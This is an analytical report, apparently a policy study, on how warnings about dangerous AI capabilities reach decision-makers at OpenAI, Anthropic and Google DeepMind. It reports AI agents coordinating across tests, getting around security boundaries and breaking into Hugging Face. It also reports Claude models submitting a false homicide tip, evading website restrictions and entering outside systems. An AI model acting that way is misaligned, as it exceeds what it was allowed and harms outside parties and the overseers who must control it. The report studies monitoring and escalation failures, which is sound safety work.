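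The June 27 decision is different, because the responders looked into the alert and judged that the test could continue. They probably had an innocent explanation, since a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Tracing an alert to such a test could seem enough to explain it, but that did not account for agents in separate tests working together. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. Even competent on-call security staff could therefore misjudge it.

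OpenAI also describes what the responders gave on June 27 as advice. It does not say who received the advice or whether anyone more senior considered stopping the test.

On July 5 and 6, the responders quickly closed the weaknesses they had found. They treated the event mainly as a security fault, and the tests resumed once they had repaired it. By July 8, agents were online again and had set up a new message board. Leaders who knew that agents had been cooperating since May would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out. Asking this might have kept the tests closed longer, although the question is easier to think of now than it was then.

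OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. For the next few days, OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face as a worried customer, until its responders found stolen login details that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about how far it was at fault. Its technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that a better outcome was possible. In the post it published the same day, OpenAI admits a mistake by saying that they "should have".

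OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages on how the agents behaved. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. The May observation, the June 27 alert and the July 5 response all came earlier, so the account of who knew about them comes from OpenAI itself. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled these early stages.

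### Emails to top executives

An earlier warning went to top executives. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed them months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, adds that the executives told the employees the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

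In this case, staff noticed a problem and told people with the power to fix it, but those people failed to act. The executives cited the release schedule as the reason.

The employees had a point. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because the company has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The emails, as reported, were also about monitoring in general, so acting on them might not have put a good enough monitor in the right place, though it would have improved OpenAI's chances.

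According to Yang's Chinese summary of the *Times* story (2026), employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman is not deeply involved. Their account does not establish who answered the emails. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve faster.

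Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) suggests that the emails were not an isolated case. Five anonymous sources told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They were concerned that outsiders such as foreign governments could obtain OpenAI's technology, which is a different problem from anticipating what a model can do. But if their account is right, a better reporting channel would not have helped, because top leaders and the board had already heard the concerns.

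Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, argues that the company should replace its management. But new managers would face much the same pressures if the people responsible for a release date also decided whether safety concerns justify a delay. The Preparedness Framework offers little help because it centers on ratings of a model's abilities, and an email about poor monitoring during tests does not obviously trigger any step in it.

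### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's new escalation rules address the June 27 decision most directly. The on-call staff that day saw no sufficient reason to stop the test. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts need a reason to let the activity continue.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model on tasks that use software tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI says the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the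 alert is a false positive. If the system and the teams meet these targets, a pause should come within an hour of detection. In the summer of 2026, about eight weeks passed between the first observation by staff and the shutdown of the tests.

It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome on June 27. The alert came from real activity, so on a strict reading it was not a false positive and staff would have had to pause the test. But they might have called it a false positive because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI is reducing this ambiguity by listing behaviour that staff must escalate. The technical report includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had evidence of in June.

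The planned protocol also covers problems that employees notice themselves, as a team did in May. OpenAI says it will sort these reports by severity and pass them on appropriately. But the 30-minute limit applies to staff who have been paged, and OpenAI has announced no equivalent deadline for a manager who hears about something odd from a colleague.

A rule like this also depends on how often the monitors are wrong. Suppose they send 20 of the most serious alerts in a week and 19 are false. Staff who investigate each one properly will sometimes run out of time and pause harmless work, and researchers waiting for results will complain. After a few weeks, it would be natural for staff to start dismissing alerts after a quick look. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models under observation. The extra work, delays and computing are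 reasonable after a break-in at another company, but OpenAI will have to keep accepting them during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI is building tools that can end a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants the most severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. For now, staff who respond to a page may end an experiment themselves. This lets people close to the problem act without first persuading an executive.

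It is less clear who has the right to restart the tests. OpenAI promises to define who can approve a restart, who can isolate systems and who can notify outsiders, but the technical report does not name anyone. The decision to resume on July 7 was at least as important as the decision to continue on June 27. By July 7, OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise and the tests had already stopped, so keeping them stopped would have required no emergency action.

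### A critical finding in a few days

OpenAI handled the warning about Astra much faster. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. Although it had not yet shown that Astra had those capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to its training and testing.

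Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had disclosed the delay voluntarily. On the available evidence, staff noticed the problem, reported it and got a response within days.

The Astra tests were only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI was already holding back some of its research because of the Hugging Face incident. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It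 later attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), a spokesperson said Astra was delayed by several weeks because everything stopped after Hugging Face and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, including on August 26, when OpenAI published its account of the break-in. The run restarted on August 28 under new security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release and said Astra would be available soon, with its most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

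### Twenty-five days instead of six months

The 2023 scenario gave OpenAI six months' notice of critical cyber abilities. With Astra, OpenAI had no notice before the ability was present, because the tests measured a model that already existed. If the notice is counted to September 1, when OpenAI declared the safeguards adequate, it was 25 days, about a seventh of the time in the scenario.

This may have been enough, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards with every launch since February, when it released its first model with a high cyber rating. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini notes that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%. OpenAI also relies on monitoring and restricted access, so a failed refusal does not necessarily lead to an attack. But we cannot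 tell from these figures whether five more months of work would have made much difference.

OpenAI could probably have had more notice. A high rating in February was a reason to prepare for a critical one, and the July break-in was a stronger sign. In the week after OpenAI admitted its role, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the incident indicated critical cyber abilities. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to one of the framework's two definitions of a critical cyber ability.

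Even so, OpenAI designated Astra as its first critical model. This is defensible, because hundreds of agents had pooled their work in July, using far more computing power than customers can normally get, and the framework rates individual models rather than groups of agents. A company trying to anticipate danger should still care what groups of agents can do, because a group may show an ability a few months before a single agent has it. If OpenAI had treated the break-in as possible evidence of critical abilities on July 20, it would have gained 18 days, almost doubling the time it had before September 1.

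OpenAI had given more advance notice in June 2025, when it described its preparations for models approaching the high level in biology. Its August 7 announcement about Astra cites recent tests and expert judgement, but no forecast. By then, OpenAI no longer assigned responsibility for forecasting to anyone by name, although a named forecaster might not have foreseen Astra either.

### Who decided about Astra

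OpenAI's announcements attribute the critical finding, the pauses and the restart to "we". Formally, the leadership makes the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The technical report on Hugging Face says that the repairs after the break-in went through OpenAI's safety governance processes, but it does not say what the advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee recommended, or whether they disagreed with anyone. The part the new head of research and safety played after the July reorganisation is also unclear.

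Knowing who decided would help outsiders predict what OpenAI will do next time. If the advisory group recommended a pause because the framework required one, a similar test result should lead to another pause, even when OpenAI is getting little public attention. If a senior executive chose caution because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, the same result might lead to a release when there is less attention and a competitor is ahead. In late September, OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Two delays in two months make it less likely that the first was a one-off reaction, but both came while OpenAI was under unusually close public scrutiny.

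## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Responsible Scaling Officer

OpenAI has not said who decided to hold back Astra. Anthropic's policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team, which has spent about four years looking for dangerous abilities in the company's models. The policy does not mention this team, which makes it harder to tell how the team's findings reach the two decision-makers.

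### A small team with an outside audience

Logan Graham, a former adviser on AI to the British prime minister, has led the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to a CV on the US Congress's website. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early project in which staff and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get dangerous biological information out of a model. They began by working out which information was dangerous and how someone would have to combine it, since a single alarming answer rarely does harm. They used a version of the model without the monitoring that customers' models have, and developed tests to measure what it could do.

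The model sometimes gave expert-level answers, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought the extra help to an attacker was probably still small but growing fairly fast, and warned that the danger could become real within two to three years. In February 2026, 31 months later, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap described its most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic defined the danger differently in the two statements, so comparing them can't settle how accurate the forecast was. Still, a company that believed the 2023 warning had time to prepare, and Anthropic had already found in the same project that filters and changes in training reduced the danger.

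The team has stayed small. Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) put it at about 15 researchers, and Graham's CV also mentions dozens of outside contractors. In March 2026, Anthropic combined it with two other research teams, and the three together had around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. According to its web page, *Frontier Red Team*, the team tests the full extent of what current systems can do and anticipates what comes next. It also builds defences, such as a service that looks for flaws in open-source software, and has written about GLM-5.3 (another developer's model) and the spread of advanced hacking skills.

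Press reports in 2025 placed the Frontier Red Team in Anthropic's policy organisation. It now belongs to the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark. When Anthropic announced the institute, it put Sarah Heck in charge of Public Policy, which argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. Having separate heads for the two groups should make it easier for governments to trust the team's measurements of what models can do.

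Either placement keeps the team out of the departments that train and sell models, so its managers aren't responsible for meeting launch dates. It also gives the team access to governments, which Graham frequently briefs, according to his CV. The institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic learns. If executives ignore a finding that the team has published, customers, officials and journalists can ask why.

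The placement also has drawbacks. The team promises on its page to provide evidence to decision-makers in "national security, policy, and industry", but does not mention Anthropic's own executives. The announcement of the institute says only that its findings will inform how the company acts. A team with 15 researchers that writes for outsiders, briefs governments and builds defensive tools has less time to spend with the people training the next model, who may be the first to see something strange.

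Publicity also affects which findings are welcome. According to *Fortune*'s headline, the team also "burnishes" the company's reputation for safety. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking both advertises the model and shows that Anthropic is careful, which probably helps the team get a hearing for it. A report that Anthropic ran its own tests carelessly does neither, so the team's public role does less to help it reach the company's leaders.

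### The officer, the chief executive and the trust

Anthropic has revised its frontier safety framework eight times since 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires a risk report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. OpenAI writes its Capabilities Reports only for releases, but Anthropic must publish on schedule even when it has no release.

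| Who | What they decide | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | How to assess the risks; they also draft the report | Comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Whether the assessment is adequate, and what to develop or release | The draft and all the comments |
| Board of directors | Changes to the policy; some risk reports | Approved reports; quarterly updates on alleged breaches |
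| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who may review reports from outside; some risk reports | Approved reports; regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards |
| At least 200 employees | Nothing | The report without redactions |

The board and the trust normally see a report after the two executives have approved it, and approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on how little its models add to existing risks. The trust's members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, also elect some of the directors and may appoint a majority over time, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. They could therefore replace directors who kept ignoring warnings, though not in time to stop a particular release.

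The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. The officer approves relevant decisions about development and release, checks that the policy has enough resources, reviews major contracts and interprets the rules in doubtful cases. Risk reports go to both the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for approval, so either could presumably refuse. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. The officer is an employee, so a dispute with the chief executive would be unequal unless the board got involved.

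Much therefore depends on who the officer is. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in the 2024 revision. The current policy does not name the officer. A co-founder has the standing to contradict a chief executive, and a scientist can tell a weak test from a strong one. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the research that a warning might stop. Anthropic gave one person both roles more than a year before OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive.

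Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who reported it from retaliation, and tell the board at once if it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something would count as a breach.

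This protects people who report rule-breaking, but a model can show a surprising ability without anyone breaking a rule. The Transparency Hub also lists an emergency system for incidents involving possible harmful use of Anthropic's services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. If an engineer noticed during training that a model had found a way around a security control, the forum would be the closest fit, because nobody would have misused a service or broken the policy. Anthropic doesn't say who has to answer a post there or how soon. OpenAI has much the same gap.

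Anthropic does have one unusual check, which is that many employees see the unredacted risk report. If 200 employees read it, a specialist whose finding was left out has a fair chance of noticing. The company used to share that version with all staff who had regular clearance, but narrowed the group in July because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Staff with regular clearance still get a lightly redacted version.

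### What happened to the promise to forecast

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, built forecasting into the tests. To pass, a model had to be far enough below the threshold for a dangerous capability that a model with six times the effective compute was supposed to be below it too.

We can convert this buffer into lead time using an example growth rate from Anthropic's current policy. In that example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A sixfold increase then takes ln(6)/ln(9) ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the buffer would last about five months. Anthropic would have less notice when it needed it most, though five months is still more than OpenAI had with Astra.

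Anthropic found it could not keep the promise. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its methods could not produce confident predictions, and had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but wrote that it might later need quantitative predictions.

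The second version of the policy replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change what models could do. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The longer interval is reasonable if models improve steadily, but riskier if abilities can appear within a few months, as forecasters have found that some do.

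Version 3.4 does not repeat the requirement for informal estimates. A risk report must set out plans for monitoring and reducing risks, but it need not estimate what next year's models will be able to do. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its argument about misaligned models, but no one has a duty under the policy to predict such changes.

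Some forecasting has moved to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for safeguards and security. The May 2026 version says that Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and lists the goals the company expects to have met by then. Anthropic hopes that making the goals public will get different departments to cooperate, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. In May, it moved the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security project from the middle of the month to the end of September, to free staff and money for more immediate security improvements. That may well be a good reason, but a forecast puts less pressure on a company when it is tied to a goal the company can move instead of a rule.

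The rewrite of February 2026 also changed what Anthropic commits to do after a warning. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It now says it cannot promise this on its own, because a careful developer that paused would leave less careful ones to set the pace of development. Kaplan gave *TIME* much the same reason, The Next Web reports. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it may pause in other cases.

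This change removes an incentive to dispute test results. Under a fixed rule, a test result can automatically stop a company, so everyone with a stake in the model has a reason to argue that the result doesn't count. Staff may find it easier to report a danger candidly when the report only starts a discussion. But two executives make the final decision, and they can accept that the warning is right and still proceed.

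### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara when they received the results of a controlled trial. The results indicated that a version of Claude that Anthropic was about to release could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells an investigation by *TIME*, the five spent hours going through the data in a hotel room but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by ten days.

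This warning passed all three points where OpenAI's had failed. The trial picked up a possible danger, the people who could interpret the results saw them before the launch, and the company changed its plan. The retelling leaves out who made the decision and what persuaded that person ten days later.

The version of the policy then in force probably helped, because it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. An unclear result was therefore a reason to wait, whereas the managers who released OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update two months later treated their testers' unclear impressions as too little to stop a launch. The subject also mattered, since an executive will hesitate longer over a possible bioweapon than over a model whose tone seems slightly off.

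But ten days was only long enough to reanalyse a trial or repeat some tests, and much too short to build a new set of safeguards. If the results had clearly shown that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would have had to hold it back for far longer or release it with whatever protections it already had. The warning had also come late. Although Anthropic had predicted this kind of danger in July 2023, the team was still working out whether it had arrived when the release was almost due.

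### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

The Frontier Red Team had also been tracking hacking skills for some time before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, which presents insights from the team, reports that in under a year Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a set of hacking exercises for secondary-school students to solving nearly all of them. Staff wrote additional exercises to check that the model had not seen the answers in training. On the harder Cybench exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. *Fortune* reported that a team member named Lucas argued in a 2025 talk that AI agents were already better at simulated attacks than many people in cybersecurity realised.

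Anthropic therefore knew that capabilities were rising, but the next advance was unusually large, about seven months ahead of trend by Epoch AI's estimate in June 2026. During internal testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws on its own, according to The Next Web. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

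Anthropic has not publicly named the person who first noticed the signs that led to its 24-hour review before the model's internal release on February 24. The Frontier Red Team is the obvious candidate, since cybersecurity is one of its main subjects. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) links the launch of Project Glasswing to model capabilities Graham described, such as hacking devices and stealing money. Neither point establishes that the team noticed the signs first, and the people training the model could have done so instead.

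Anthropic has also not named who decided to withhold the model. Under the policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would be expected to decide, but Anthropic says the policy did not require this decision. One likely reason is that the policy's list of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive positions and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote in December 2025 to meet legal requirements.

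By July, three months after the announcement, Anthropic had revised the policy three times without adding such an entry. An ability that leads a company to hold back its best model seems important enough for a threshold in the policy that says who decides, though Anthropic may believe that the compliance framework is enough. Without such a threshold, a future executive could release a similar model without violating any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the specialists who objected would have no violation to report.

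The decision looks good. Anthropic acted on a warning before public release, giving up sales so that defenders had a chance to repair software first. It also had six weeks between opening the model to its staff and announcing the restriction, compared with ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A false tip and a late search

Anthropic did much worse in 2026 at noticing what its models did during ordinary tests. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was doing an automated exercise in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

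According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently thought about harm but had not anticipated a false police tip.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police first heard of the tip on Wednesday, October 7, two days before Anthropic published its report. Police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By the dates in the press reports, 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police, closer to three months. The coverage does not include the date Anthropic's staff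 first knew, so most of the delay could have been in detecting the tip or in telling anyone about it.

In other cases covered by the October 9 report, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers, got around restrictions to reach data that websites sold, and submitted forms on another government site when they should have stopped before submitting. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that a model works around an obstacle to its task instead of giving up. The company briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies and notified each agency. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

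A search earlier in the year helps explain why such things could go unnoticed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, unnoticed since January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a real system.

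Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were similar or worse. Anthropic deserves credit for making this serious effort after an incident. But the incidents were already in its own records, and staff found the fourth partly by luck, because an outside reviewer needed files.

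Another team seems to be responsible for this work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the page of the group that studies the risks of model behaviour, lists both the September assessment and the October report. Specialists in behaviour are well suited to asking why a model ignored a restriction. This arrangement also means that people other than those who run a hacking test examine what happened in it.

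This case probably differs from the two earlier warnings more in timing and attention than in which team was involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview were new models approaching release, and people were waiting for their test results. Haiku 4.5 was carrying out a routine exercise, and no launch depended on how it behaved. A company that looks for surprising capabilities mainly in new models will tend to overlook what a smaller model does during routine work.

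Anthropic had begun to address this before October. Its August risk report has sections on automated monitoring of training and evaluations and on a review before internal deployment. Its roadmap sets a January 2027 goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for worrying behaviour. Such records would help only if someone receives the search results and has a deadline to act on them, and the published goal does not specify that deadline.

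### Who measures the speed-up of AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, so Anthropic gives AI research its own threshold. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, and also twice the rate it would expect without such help. In that case, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. Few other parts of the policy let an expectation have formal consequences before the event.

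The definition has been hard to settle. Two weeks before it replaced the old policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier threshold for automated research, but said the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like. It then revised the new definition in April and again in July. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stayed the same because other sources of progress were slowing.

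Its reasoning is that a steady trend will probably continue and that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but AI's hidden contribution also matters for anticipating surprising capabilities. Suppose AI accounts for half of all progress while human contributions have fallen by half. Someone who tracked only the total would see normal progress and miss that it could speed up suddenly if human contributions recovered.

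The policy does not assign this measurement to a named team. Internal experts prepare the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. If Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the company's research leaders is helping to judge how far AI has taken over that research. The Anthropic Institute, with its planned forecasting group, would be a natural alternative. When Anthropic announced the institute, it publicly asked who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves, but it has not announced any role for the forecasting group in applying the threshold.

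It matters who is responsible for the measurement because the result can trigger an external review. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must have an external reviewer examine any risk report on that model that omits important information. The executives whose decisions the reviewer would examine therefore have a large say in whether the review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review without waiting for them, and its regular briefings on tests and training should give it some basis for deciding when to do so.

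## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta: AI developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft's AI teams and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that also sell advertising, software or cloud computing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides build and sell AI models. In these larger companies, the staff who test a model may work in a lab or a central safety unit, while those who put it into a search engine or an office program work in another division under another executive. The larger companies also have more people to review a release, including lawyers, privacy staff and compliance officers whose departments are older than the AI lab.

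Extra reviewers at a large company make a warning less likely to reach the top if they are added to a single chain, but more likely if they form a second one. If everyone who receives a warning passes it on four times out of five, a warning that has to go through three people in turn reaches the top about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the testers can send it up two separate chains of three people, at least one copy arrives about 76% of the time. These figures are invented, and a second chain would help less in practice because real reviewers influence each other.

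### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, published its first frontier safety framework in May 2024. The fourth version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research.

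Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. The 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels", which concern less serious harm.

| Threshold | What it means when a model crosses it | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment | Studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
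| Tracked capability level | Without safeguards, the model could cause significant but not severe harm | Applies safeguards in proportion and assesses the risk that remains |
| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model could cause severe harm | Does the same, and writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The right distance between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 5 points a month, and full assessments are four months apart. A model could gain 20 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 60. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, a model could gain 20 points in only two months. Google would then have to test every two months or lower the threshold to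 40. Under the framework, Google "may" do either when its safety buffer is no longer adequate.

Someone at Google therefore has to estimate the speed of progress to set the threshold, even if nobody calls this forecasting. Anthropic found that it could not keep a similar buffer. Google's is easier to keep because it can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Google has kept it.

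Google calls the tests "early warning evaluations". Staff try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that a determined user would, so that the tests measure what people could build with it. Google must make a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Staff then compare each newly trained version with the last fully assessed one, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. They repeat the full assessment if the new version is meaningfully more capable and they believe this could undermine the case that the model is safe.

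Google may also apply this comparison to models that are not at the frontier. That is sensible, since Anthropic's false police tip came from a small model doing routine work. But general benchmarks mostly detect general improvement, so a version that had become much better only at finding software flaws could pass the comparison without triggering a full assessment.

Cybersecurity is the area where Google's models have been past an alert threshold the longest. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold, and said it was speeding up work on safeguards in response. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was also past the threshold. According to the Google document quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was past it too, and was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still short of the critical level.

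Google therefore had months of notice that a critical cyber model might be coming, whereas OpenAI had 25 days with Astra. But when an alert stays on for several models in a row, it no longer helps staff distinguish a model barely past the alert threshold from one nearly at the critical level. A tracked level between the two might help, but Google has so far introduced tracked levels only for weapons and for models that might evade human control.

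### Who reviews the response plan

Most of Google's response plans for alerts will consist mainly of safeguards, such as better monitoring or stronger protection against theft of the model. But if staff conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because a threshold that is too low produces false alarms. But a team with a launch date would also want the change, so the people who approve the plan should be able to refuse.

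The second version of the framework, from February 2025, was more specific about who these people were. Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly and, where appropriate, to assess the likelihood of exceptional new capabilities "before and during training". The framework named three bodies that might review and approve a response plan: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg led, would also check periodically how the lab was applying the framework.

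The combination made sense because Legg's council could judge whether a test result was alarming, and the corporate council could bind divisions that the lab does not control. But the framework listed the councils as examples joined by "and/or", so Google could choose which of them saw a given plan. It included no rule for what would happen if they disagreed.

The April 2026 version names none of the three. An "appropriate governance function" must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached a tracked or critical level. A new governance section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that escalation procedures exist, but describes neither. This version has no equivalent of the promise to assess likely capabilities before training.

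Google has not published the reporting line from its testers to the people who can hold back a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the section for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well answer these questions clearly in internal documents. But without seeing those documents, an outsider who learns that Google released a model despite a warning cannot tell whether somebody overruled the testers or the warning never reached the people who could hold back the model.

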